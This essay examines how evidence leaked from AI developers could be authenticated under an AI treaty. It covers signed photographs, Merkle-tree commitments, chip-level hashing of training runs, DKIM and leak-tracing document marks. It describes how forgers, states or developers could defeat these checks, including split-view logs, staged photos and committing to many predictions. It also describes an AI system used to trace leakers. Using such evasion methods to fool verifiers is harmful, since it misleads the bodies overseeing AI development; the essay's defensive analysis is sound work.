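Suppose an engineer photographs a row of server racks with a Google Pixel 10. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe Google's part of the process, and C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the standard behind it:

1. The phone creates a new secret key inside its security chip. A certificate authority run by Google checks that the request comes from a genuine phone with recently patched software and the real camera app. It then issues a certificate that vouches for the key.
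2. The camera app makes a JPEG file and computes its hash.
3. The app writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as its hash and the fact that a camera captured it.
4. The app lists the assertions in a claim, and the security chip signs the claim with the secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the app stores in the file.
5. The phone adds a signed timestamp from a clock that its user cannot reset. The clock keeps running without a connection for as long as the phone stays on.
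6. If the engineer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest that records the crop and refers back to the first.
7. The verification body's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and traces the certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

If someone changes the picture without recording the change, the hash no longer matches. They can delete the manifest, but they cannot write a new one in the Pixel's name without getting the phone to sign it.

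The edit history can be detailed. In a talk on photo metadata, Bray (2025) showed a record from Adobe's Lightroom that listed changes to exposure and sharpness and a rotated crop. But each program records its own edits, so the history is only as reliable as the least secure program involved. Apple (2026), which has built a rival system, argues that a failure anywhere in this chain can compromise the picture in a way the viewer can't detect.

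Timestamps are another weak point. Bray's Pixel 10 example labelled the time "untrusted", although Google advertises the phone's secure clock. This may be because C2PA keeps a separate list of trusted timestamp authorities, which it was still adding to its programme in May 2025, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). The software company Camera Bits said in PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) that most cameras that sign photographs did not provide timestamps as of February 2026. Without a timestamp, the body may be unable to tell whether a camera signed a picture before or after its certificate expired.

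### Which devices sign

C2PA has two assurance levels for products that sign files. The higher, Level 2, requires dedicated hardware to protect the secret key, according to *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions*, published by the certificate seller SSL.com. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, and its camera app signs every JPEG automatically. When C2PA launched its conformance programme, it let manufacturers declare their own compliance without an outside audit. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that the certificate in a signed file records the assurance level. A verification body should read the level there, because an individual device can have a lower level than its model's maximum.

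The camera makers Leica, Nikon, Canon, Fujifilm and Panasonic have products that support the standard, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phone adds credentials only to pictures made or edited with AI. Canon launched a system for newsrooms in May 2026, starting with two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II. Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms* reports that the system adds trusted timestamps and that Reuters helped to test it.

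Signing is less widely available for video than for still images. PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025) reports that Sony introduced signed video on five cameras in October 2025. But Sony's page for individual photographers, *Camera Authenticity Solution*, says that as of December 2026 the service covers only still images, so video signing is apparently for news organisations. Google said in May 2026 that the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 would sign video within weeks, according to FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026).

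The standard also allows credentials on audio files, but all these systems are for pictures and video, so an insider who secretly records a manager's voice on an ordinary phone will probably have no signature. Voice recordings are also among the easiest evidence to fake.

Apple released its system, Apple Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. It works only with the main camera and only if the user turns on a special mode. The image sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them. Other systems sign a picture after software has processed it, which gives an attacker a chance to substitute false pixels before the signing. If the user later wants a viewable reference image, the phone sends the signed raw pixels, called a "digital negative", to Apple's servers, which check the signature, process the picture and sign the result.

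Apple also proves the time of capture differently. The phone collects a signed timestamp every 15 minutes on average, and another after taking a photograph. The photograph must have been taken between that timestamp and the one before it.

### A true record of a false scene

Someone who photographs a fake picture on a screen gets a valid signature, because the camera did capture what was in front of it. Sony addresses this by measuring depth. Objects in a real room are at different distances, whereas a screen is flat, so depth data can show that the camera was pointed at a display. According to Photo Rumors' *Sony is the first camera company to introduce video content authenticity solution*, the depth check also works for video. Other checks look for the fine patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen's pixel grid.

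Apple's servers examine the raw data for signs that it did not come from one of Apple's sensors. But *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this analysis also looks for photographs of screens, which evidence apps have long checked for. Gregory has worked on trusted cameras for the human rights organisation WITNESS for more than a decade.

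Depth checks are much less useful for insider evidence than for news photographs. An engineer who wants to show the verification body a chat log or a training dashboard may have no better option than to photograph a monitor. The picture would fail a depth test even though it is genuine. A forger could type a false conversation and photograph it on a similar monitor. The camera would sign both pictures, and their depth data would look the same.

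Staged scenes are even harder to detect. A forger could photograph real racks in a lawful data centre and claim they were in a hidden one. The signature would help the body rule out an AI-generated image, but it would not verify the forger's claim about where the racks were.

### When keys, software or institutions fail

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, and eight days later it confirmed a fault. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a user named Adam Horshack had shown that someone could use the camera's multiple-exposure function to make it sign a picture from another camera, without breaking any cryptography.

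Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon said nobody could rely on the credentials already attached to pictures, so honest photographers lost their proof too. The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless a user changed the settings. Horshack's test images failed only when he forced that check, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). A verification body would have to turn on the check and recheck old evidence whenever a manufacturer revoked anything. Apple can revoke one photograph or everything from one sensor, which should invalidate fewer honest photographs.

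Phones have the same problem. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) reported that compromised Android phones can produce validly signed forgeries, and included an AI-generated picture that passed as an unedited Pixel photograph. Lynch and Hanna had already acknowledged that the Pixel's guarantees depend on up-to-date software. Level 2 offers the least protection against intelligence services that plant reports, which are the most serious threat to a treaty and are better placed than most forgers to compromise a phone.

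A state might not need a technical attack to get a fake recording signed. Certificate authorities that meet C2PA's policy can join the trust list, and a government could order one on its territory to vouch for a key held by its own agents. It could also pressure a manufacturer. Apple's servers sign every finished reference image, so China could dismiss an iPhone photograph of a Chinese data centre by claiming that the US government had made Apple sign it. The United States could make a similar claim about a photograph from a Chinese phone. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on acceptable manufacturers and authorities before there is a particular photograph to dispute.

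### How much a signature should count

Many genuine photographs will arrive without a signature. Most phones in use do not sign their photographs, social platforms and messaging apps often strip metadata, and a screenshot does not carry the original's manifest. A channel that accepts original files would avoid some of these losses. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can make people trust a picture less, and a verification body should not discount a picture for that reason.

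Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of genuine insider photographs have a valid signature from capture and 1% of forged ones do. If the body initially thought a photograph equally likely to be genuine or forged, a signature would raise the probability that it is genuine to 91%, while the lack of one would lower it only to 48%. If forgers got valid signatures on 5% of their fakes by photographing more of them on screens, a signed photograph would be only 67% likely to be genuine.

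### What a signature can reveal about the source

Secure sites commonly ban personal phones, so an engineer inside a hidden data centre may not be able to take any photographs. Signed photographs are more likely to come from places with looser rules, such as a construction site, a loading dock or a supplier's warehouse.

An insider who manages to take a photograph has to worry that the file could identify them. C2PA does not require a signer's name. Google goes further and gives each Pixel photograph its own key and certificate, so nobody can link an anonymous picture to one that the same person posted publicly. Its certificate authority does not log internet addresses that could identify the phone's owner. Apple puts the same company signature on all reference images for a similar reason.

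These protections are uneven. To authenticate a photograph, an iPhone sends its sensor's unique hardware identifiers to Apple's servers, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026). Apple designed those servers so that even its staff cannot see the data, but the insider has to trust the design. Nikon's users had to request a certificate through its cloud service. When Nikon revoked the certificates, it emailed registered customers individually, according to the notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Nikon therefore had a list of people who had signed up to authenticate photographs, and a government might demand such a list.

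The time of capture may endanger an insider more than the device's identity does. Suppose 400 people can enter a server hall, but entry records show that only six were there during a particular 15-minute period. A timestamp that narrow would reduce the employer's list of suspects to six. If the insider's iPhone had no connection during a ten-hour shift, Apple's two timestamps would be at least ten hours apart. The list would then be much longer, but the timestamps would also be less useful to investigators. A Pixel records the moment of capture even without a connection, which makes the evidence better but the insider easier to identify.

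Apple does not need the phone's location to authenticate a picture. This protects the source, but the verification body must then work out where the server racks are.

### Hiding details without losing the proof

Insiders could protect themselves by blacking out a colleague's face, a serial number or a reflection in a cabinet door. With an ordinary signature, the edited image no longer matches the signed hash. Apple's system has a related problem, because its reference image shows everything the sensor captured, including any face the insider blurs in the normal copy.

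C2PA already allows limited redaction of metadata. A claim lists each assertion by its hash, so a program can delete an assertion, such as the location, and leave its hash in place. The original signature still matches the claim, and a new manifest records the deletion.

A camera could apply the same idea to the picture. It would divide the image into, say, 100 tiles, combine each tile with its own random number, hash each result and sign the list of 100 hashes. An insider could then remove three tiles and send the other 97 with their random numbers. The verification body would recompute 97 hashes, take the remaining three from the list and check the signature. Because the insider would withhold the random numbers for the three missing tiles, nobody could test a guess about what those tiles showed against their hashes.

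This method handles removed tiles but not resizing or compression, which change every pixel. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, are more flexible. For example, someone could prove to the body that they have a photograph with a valid signature from an accepted camera, and that the picture they submitted is that photograph with one rectangle blacked out and its size halved. The body could check this without seeing the original. A suitably designed proof would also hide the certificate, which matters for cameras that use the same one repeatedly.

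To make the proof, a program turns the signature check and each permitted edit into many equations, then produces a short proof that it has numbers that solve them all. A 12-megapixel colour photograph contains 36 million colour values, so this takes much more computation than the edit itself. Researchers have built these proofs for simple edits such as cropping and resizing, but the camera systems described above do not appear to offer them.

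The list of permitted edits has to be short, because even cropping can mislead if it removes a sign that identifies the equipment as a training mock-up. The body should at least learn how much of the picture is missing and where. It could ask the insider to show the full photograph to one inspector in person.

### Evidence apps

Human rights groups faced these problems years before phone makers did. Gregory writes that WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building tools for trustworthy photographs and video about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Their work became ProofMode, an app that records supporting data when a photograph or video is taken.

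The International Bar Association's app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, hashes each recording at capture and stores data about the time, the place and nearby networks. The user can then send the recording to a secure archive run by the organisation. This allows the organisation to explain to a court how it has kept the file since, which a signature alone cannot show.

The app's best-known success in court came in 2018, when a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity. The prosecution's evidence included photographs taken with the app. Victims also testified, so the verdict does not show that the photographs would have been enough alone. The case also provides little evidence about whether the app could withstand a forgery prepared by a state.

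A verification body could run a similar app and archive, but it would have to change what the app records. Location data helps link a photograph of a grave to a village. The same data on a photograph from a secret data centre could help investigators, but it could also expose the source if it leaked. The app could encrypt the location so that only the verification body could read it, though someone would still have to carry a phone with the app past the site's guards.

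### Cameras that the verification body seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, avoids many of these problems by using its own cameras. Its inspectors install the cameras at declared nuclear sites, in housings with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. The cameras sign their images, and inspectors later compare the images with the site's records.

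An AI verification body could do the same at the doors and loading docks of declared data centres. The body would know where each camera was and when it recorded, and would have no anonymous source to protect. Inspectors could also check the view in person, which would make it harder to fool a camera by putting a picture in front of it. The host state would want to be sure the cameras did not spy on its developers, so both sides might inspect the design and take apart a few randomly chosen units.

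The host can still refuse to cooperate. In June 2022, Iran removed IAEA cameras from several nuclear sites. Inspectors knew the record had a gap, but not what had happened during it. A hidden data centre would have no inspection cameras, and a camera at a declared one would show people and equipment but not what the chips were training.

Sealed cameras would be most valuable alongside insider reports. Suppose an anonymous engineer alleges that a developer moved 2,000 chips out of a declared data centre on the night of 3 March. The engineer's photograph of the crates might be staged. If the sealed camera at the loading dock shows crates leaving that night, the verification body has independent corroboration and can ask the developer where the crates went.

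## Tamper-evident logs and hashes committed in advance

Cameras can sign photographs, but most of what an engineer could leak is ordinary files, such as memos, chat messages, invoices and the settings for training runs. An AI developer could make these files checkable by giving the verification body a commitment every day. A commitment is a hash that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. If a record later leaks, the body can check whether the developer's systems held exactly that record on the day in question. The developer doesn't have to publish anything, and records that never leak stay secret from the body.

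### How a daily commitment would work

1. Whenever someone saves a document, sends a message or starts a training run, the developer's software attaches a salt (a long random number) to the record and hashes the two together.
2. At the end of the day, the software combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, remains. The whole structure is called a Merkle tree.
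3. The developer signs the root and lodges it with the verification body, which notes the date.
4. If a record leaks, the body recomputes the root from the record, its salt and a few other hashes from the tree. If the result matches the root on file, the record was in the tree.

The extra hashes in step 4 form an inclusion proof. In a tree of four records with hashes A, B, C and D, the software computes E from A and B, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. To check the third record, the body computes C from the leaked file, so it needs only D and E from the tree. It combines C with D to get F, then E with F to get the root. If a forger had changed one character of the record, the computed root would be different.

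Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is slightly more than a billion, a proof for one record among a billion needs 30 hashes. Each hash is 32 bytes in the common SHA-256 format, so the whole proof is 960 bytes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes the same construction for committing to the documents in a training dataset.

The salts serve the same purpose as the random numbers attached to the tiles of a signed photograph. An inclusion proof contains the hash of the record next to the leaked one, and without a salt, anyone with the proof could test guesses about that record's contents.

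But the verification body also needs the salt to check a leaked record. If the developer keeps the salts in a separate database, the body can't test a memo that an insider has copied, and asking the developer for the salt would reveal what had leaked. A treaty could require the software to store each salt inside its file. The developer could also submit all the record hashes along with the root. A billion hashes take up 32 gigabytes, which is cheap to store, and the body could then look up a leaked record without telling anyone. This would work even if the developer had since destroyed the original.

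The copy has to be exact, so the body could not test a photograph of a screen or a retyped memo unless someone reconstructed the original file character for character.

### From newspaper notices to website certificates

In 1991, the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed using a chain of hashes to date documents, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) recounts. Each link depends on the one before, so nobody can later insert a document between existing links. But someone checking a document might have to follow a long chain to reach a link they trust.

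Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this problem with hash trees. They suggested printing each day's root hash in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep copies and nobody could alter them all. A member of the team later told the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994) that they had printed a root hash in the Sunday New York Times every week for more than two years. Bayer and colleagues also imagined a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only a summary hash to an outside service, which is close to what a treaty would require of an AI developer.

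A treaty might last for decades, and hash functions can become insecure in that time. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew a timestamp before this happens, by using a newer method to stamp the document and its old certificate together. Stamping only the old certificate is not enough, because a forger who can break the old hash function could make a different document that fits it. A developer would therefore have to rehash the underlying records, which a verification body that held only roots could not do for it.

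*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed for cases where nobody trusts its keeper. The log can produce inclusion proofs, as well as proofs that its latest version still contains everything from an earlier one. In a log of 80 million events, an inclusion proof took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a simple chain. The program could add 10,500 events per second, or about 900 million a day, if other computers made the signatures. Computing power should therefore not stop a developer from keeping such a log.

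Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Anyone can search the logs for wrongly issued certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that browsers should eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. Nothing similar forces a developer to log its memos, because staff can read and act on an unlogged memo.

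### Committing to training runs

AI chips could enforce logging in the way browsers do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip's built-in software pause the chip at random moments and hash the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. In one version, the chip sends the signed hash to a server trusted by the verification body, and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it.

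Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they found, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights, including the data, settings and saved intermediate versions of the model. Assuming the world had 10 million chips, Shavit estimated that inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability by sampling about 232,000 of them a year. This would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The limit in the MIRI draft is ten times lower, so enforcing it this way would take roughly ten times as many inspections.

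Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to the data and settings before training starts. Nobody knows at that point which weights the chips will record, so the developer cannot work backwards from those weights to an innocent-looking transcript. How to do this is unclear for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because much of the data does not exist until training is under way. Developers used reinforcement learning heavily for DeepSeek-R1 and many later models.

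The verification body would still have to tell a true transcript from a false one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that small language models briefly memorise the text they have just trained on. They measure this with a simple subtraction:

memorisation of a text = average error on unseen texts − error on this text

The result jumps when the model trains on the text, then gradually falls. If a developer claims to have used certain texts between two saved versions of a model, the later version should show the jump. Choi and colleagues combined this test with others, including re-running short segments of training, using as little as 1.3% of the original computation. They do not claim their methods are provably robust, and they expect a check that uses so little computation to miss a change to only a few texts.

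Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model can show the jump for every declared text and still have trained on undeclared ones. Their system adds an entry to a signed chain at every training step. Each entry contains hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model before and after the step. The software replays randomly selected steps to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded change. A verifier can then ask whether training used a particular text.

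On a model with about 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by up to 19% and increased memory use by up to 11%. Shavit had warned that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter this program's behaviour, which seems optimistic if an intelligence service is helping the developer.

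In *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for auditing training, the developer must post all its commitments before anyone draws the segments to check. If 5% of the segments were false and the body opened 60 at random, it would have a 95% chance of opening at least one false segment. In any such audit, a developer that knew the selection before committing could make sure the chosen segments were honest.

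Other recent proposals log the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Mandato* (2026) links the entries in a chain and can store hashes in place of sensitive details, while *Right to History* borrows the design of Certificate Transparency. If AI takes over more engineering work, an agent's log could be the only record of a decision that human engineers would have discussed by email.

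### Records that are false or missing

A valid inclusion proof shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the record may still be false. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could put garbage in their log. An engineer with a grudge could invent a secret training run, describe it in the company chat on Monday, wait for the software to commit the message, and send it to the verification body on Friday with a valid proof. The log would at least show whose account the message came from, so he could not easily attribute it to his manager.

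A developer could also log two records of the same training run, a true one and a false one that makes the run look harmless, and produce the false one when asked. Giving each run a single fixed place in the tree would prevent this.

Omission is harder to prevent, because a party that hides a training run will also keep the run's records out of the log. The table shows what the body could conclude about a leaked memo that it initially thought equally likely to be genuine or forged. The figures are invented and based on the assumption that 0.1% of forgers get a forged memo into the log, for instance by breaking into an employee's account.

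| Subject of the memo | Share of genuine memos in the log | Chance that the memo is genuine if it is in the log | Chance that the memo is genuine if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared project | 95% | 99.9% | 5% |
| A hidden project | 10% | 99% | 47% |

A missing entry is therefore strong evidence of forgery only if the developer had no reason to leave the record out. The most valuable leaks are about hidden projects. In those cases, a missing entry is almost no evidence of forgery, though the accused party will certainly cite it as proof that the leak is fake.

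The treaty could make omission harder by requiring mail servers, chat systems and the software that assigns work to chips to log everything automatically. A party could still give a hidden team separate computers. But everyone on that team would then know they were bypassing a log the treaty requires, and any of them could report this without copying a file.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a registry of what their chips do and show that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation. A data centre with 4,000 H100s has 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, so a registry that left a tenth of the time unexplained would leave room for a prohibited run. The registry also doesn't cover chips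 that the party never declared.

Logging everything could also reveal more than the parties want. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a US–Chinese agreement that would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. He warns that even summary data may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A root alone doesn't reveal that pace, but the number of entries would show when a developer was busy. The developer could hide this by adding random entries until every day's tree was the same size.

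### Different roots for different observers

A dishonest developer could prepare two trees for the same day, one containing an incriminating message and one without it. It could show its employees the root of the first and lodge the root of the second with the verification body. An employee who leaked the message would have an inclusion proof that looked valid to her but failed against the lodged root. The Austrian security centre A-SIT calls this a split-view attack.

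The simplest defence is for the body to publish every root it receives. A root is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing, and an employee's software could compare the published root with the one the developer had shown her. Observers can also exchange the roots they have seen, a practice engineers call gossip.

Another defence is to use witnesses, independent computers that sign a root only after checking that it is consistent with earlier ones. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses. If there were five witnesses and each root needed four signatures, a developer could get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least three witnesses signed both. The United States, China and three neutral states could each run one witness. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that witnesses do not check whether the logged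 material is genuine.

Some logs for AI systems lack this protection. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a prototype for recording AI policy decisions that has neither gossip nor witnesses. A treaty log would need gossip, witnesses or both, because the developer and its government may both want to deceive the verification body.

### Commitments made by the source

An insider can commit a hash without the developer's cooperation. She could hash a file, publish the hash and keep the file until it was safe to reveal. The hash would prove only that the file existed by the time the hash was published.

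An early date is most useful when the file contains something that nobody outside the project could have known yet. Suppose an insider commits to a memo in March stating that an unannounced site will start drawing 40 megawatts on 12 June. If the electricity supplier's records later confirm this, she cannot have written the memo after the event. Bayer and colleagues note that to prove a document was made after a certain moment, its creator must include something unpredictable from that moment, such as a newspaper headline.

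A forger can make a guess look like inside knowledge by committing to many versions and revealing only the one that turns out to be right. For example, ten yes-or-no predictions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, so a forger who prepares a memo for each combination will have one that gets all ten right. One Merkle root can cover all the memos, so the forger needs only one commitment.

*TOPO* (2024) deals with a related problem in science, where researchers could run many analyses and publish only the one they like. Under its scheme, they sign a public commitment to their analysis, so that others can hold them accountable if they never publish it. An anonymous source can avoid this accountability by lodging each commitment under a different identity.

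In-person visits would help limit how many hashes a source can commit. The whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues propose bars employees from handing over digital copies of models, data or code, but a hash is not a copy. The verification body could accept one hash per employee at each visit and require that it cover a single file, not the root of a tree. A forger would then need 1,024 visits to cover every combination of ten yes-or-no predictions. Without such a limit, the body should ask how many commitments a source has made and give little credit for a successful prediction if the source will not open the rest.

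### Signatures that ordinary systems already make

Some leaked files carry useful signatures that were added for reasons unrelated to treaties. Most large email providers and companies use DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which helps stop spammers from faking a sender's address. The sender's mail server signs the text of each message and selected details, usually including the sender, date and subject. The matching public key is in the internet's public directory of domain names, so anyone who still has the key and the original message file can check the signature years later.

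A valid DKIM signature on an email from a chip supplier would show that the supplier's server sent that exact text. This would rule out a forger who had only a language model, though not one who had broken into the supplier's email account. Forwarded copies usually lose the signature, mail between colleagues may never have had one, and DKIM does not cover chat messages.

Companies periodically replace their DKIM keys and remove the old ones from the directory, so the verification body should keep its own dated archive of keys. If an old secret key leaks, or its owner deliberately publishes it, anyone can forge emails that appear to date from when the key was in use. The renewal method of Bayer and colleagues also helps here, because an insider who lodges a hash of an email and its signature today can later show that both existed before the key became public.

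Websites usually do not sign the pages they send. A browser and a website encrypt their connection with keys that both hold, so a saved copy of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the website sent. The user could have fabricated a page and encrypted it with the same keys. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, prevents this by splitting the browser's share of the keys between the user and a second party, the notary, so that neither can read or forge the website's messages alone. After the session, the user can reveal selected parts of a page and prove which website sent them. The website doesn't have to cooperate or know about it.

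With the verification body as notary, an employee in a developer's finance department could log in to a cloud company's billing page and prove that it showed a charge for 4,000 chips in May, while hiding the account number and her name. The proof would be worth much less for a page that users can edit, such as a shared document, because she could have typed the text herself.

Internal websites are more difficult because outsiders usually cannot reach them, and a connection from the company's network to a notary might expose the insider. The developer may also have issued the site's certificate itself, leaving the notary with no independent way to tell the real site from an imitation. A treaty could require developers to file these certificates in advance, along with their email keys and daily roots.

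## Marked copies and anonymous proof of employment

A commitment can show that a developer held a particular file, but the verification body needs an exact copy to test it. Some companies give each reader a slightly different version of a document so that they can trace leaks. These marks can survive retyping, so the body could use them to check a memo even without the original file. But a mark that shows a memo is genuine can also show who leaked it. Anonymous signatures avoid this by proving that someone at the developer vouches for a file without revealing who.

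### How each reader gets a different copy

The software that sends out a memo picks places where two versions would do equally well, such as "I am" or "I'm", or one space or two after a full stop. Each choice counts as a 0 or a 1, and together the choices form a code. Each extra choice doubles the number of possible copies, so 13 choices give 8,192, enough for a developer with 5,000 staff to send each of them a different one.

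Elon Musk says Tesla caught a leaker in 2008 by sending staff emails that looked identical but had different patterns of single and double spaces. The Intercept (2022) found conflicting accounts. According to a biography of Musk, he retyped the leaked letter and searched printer logs for a document of about the same size. Two news outlets reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier.

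Tesla also reportedly varied the wording of an email, so that some copies had "I am" and others "I'm". The company's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to everyone. Staff could compare it with theirs, or leak his instead.

Retyping a document removes marks in the spacing or the font, but not marks in the wording. A developer can also put a different fact in each copy. Suppose it suspects five engineers and tells each one a different false address for a new data centre. If the verification body asks to inspect one of those addresses, the developer learns which engineer disclosed it, and the inspectors find nothing.

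### When readers compare copies

Two engineers who compare their memos can see every place where the copies differ. With random 13-choice codes, they will find six or seven differences on average. They can then mix the two versions into a third that matches neither. Because 5,000 of the 8,192 possible codes are in use, there is about a 61% chance that the mixture matches an innocent colleague's copy.

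In 2003, the mathematician Gábor Tardos described codes that can withstand such comparisons. The codes rely on colluders being unable to spot a mark where all their copies agree. For each marked place, the software secretly sets how common each variant will be, then assigns the variants to readers at random in those proportions. After a leak, it scores every reader by how well their copy matches the leaked one, with more points for matching a rare variant.

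Suppose 10% of copies have "I'm" in one place, and the leaked copy does too. Each reader whose copy has "I'm" gains 3 points, and every other reader loses a third of a point. An innocent reader's expected change is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. Over many places, innocent readers' scores tend to stay near zero, while at least one colluder's score should rise well above zero, because the colluders built the leaked version from their own copies.

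The number of marks in Tardos's original scheme is approximately:

marks = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code can withstand, and ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent reader. To keep the chance of accusing any of 5,000 innocent staff below 1%, ε must be 2 in a million. The code then needs about 5,200 marks to withstand two colluders and 131,000 to withstand ten. Later researchers greatly reduced the factor of 100, but Tardos proved that the number of marks must grow with the square of c. A one-page memo, unlike a film, doesn't have room for thousands of marks, so two insiders who trust each other can defeat the marks in most memos.

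### How investigators find leakers without marks

In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), printed a secret report and mailed it to The Intercept. The scans The Intercept published contained barely visible yellow dots, which many colour laser printers add to every page. Fortune (2017) reported that anyone could decode the dots with a public tool to find the printer's serial number and the print date, 9 May.

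The affidavit by the FBI agent Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, does not mention the dots, although Fortune (2018) wrote that they "no doubt clinched the case". By Garrick's account, the news outlet gave the agency a copy of the report while preparing its story. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. An audit found that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet from her work computer. She confessed four days after the outlet contacted the agency. EFF, a digital rights organisation that has studied the dots, thinks they may have played no part in the investigation.

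The dots could help authenticate a leaked page by linking it to a developer's printer. But since anyone can read the pattern, a forger could probably imitate it. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden found that printing extra dots can hide the pattern, so a page without readable dots may still be genuine.

The leak investigations reported at AI developers apparently did not use marked copies. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* described a system with access to OpenAI's internal documents and staff messages. Security staff give it a news article, and it finds files containing the same information and lists who could open them. The account comes from one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the system has caught anyone.

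In September, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but all three deny sharing anything confidential with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. An insider who removes every mark from a document could still be caught through access records or a phone search.

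### Using the mark to check a document

A forger who has never seen a marked copy has to guess a code. With 13-choice codes, 61% of guesses would match one that the developer had issued, so a match would prove little. Longer codes solve this problem. Suppose the developer issues 5,000 random codes of 40 bits, meaning 40 two-way choices. There are about 1.1 trillion such codes, so the chance that a guess is valid is:

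5,000 / 2^40 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−9

That is about 5 in a billion. Even a forger who sent 1,000 memos with different guesses would have about a 5 in a million chance of getting one right.

The memo needs 40 places suitable for marks, so marking works poorly for chat messages and training configurations. It also fails if insiders mix their copies to protect themselves, because the mixture would almost certainly match no issued code and a genuine memo would look forged.

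A valid code also doesn't prove that the unmarked words are unaltered. Someone with a real copy could change the number of chips and leave the marks alone.

The greatest danger is to the source, because the developer keeps a list of which code went to whom. If the verification body asks the developer whether a code is valid, the developer can look up the leaker's name. The Intercept took a similar risk when it gave the NSA a copy of Winner's document.

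### Testing a code without a name

The developer could instead lodge the valid codes in advance, without names:

1. For each document, its software makes a random code for every reader and marks the copies by a published rule, so that anyone can read the code in a copy.
2. The software hashes the codes, shuffles the hashes and lodges them with the verification body under the document's reference number. The developer alone keeps the names.
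3. If a copy leaks, the body reads its code, hashes it and looks for a match on its own computers.

A match shows that the developer issued the code, but not to whom. The reference number matters because searching the codes for every document would produce false matches. If the developer had lodged 5,000 codes for each of a million documents, a guessed code would match one of those codes about 0.5% of the time.

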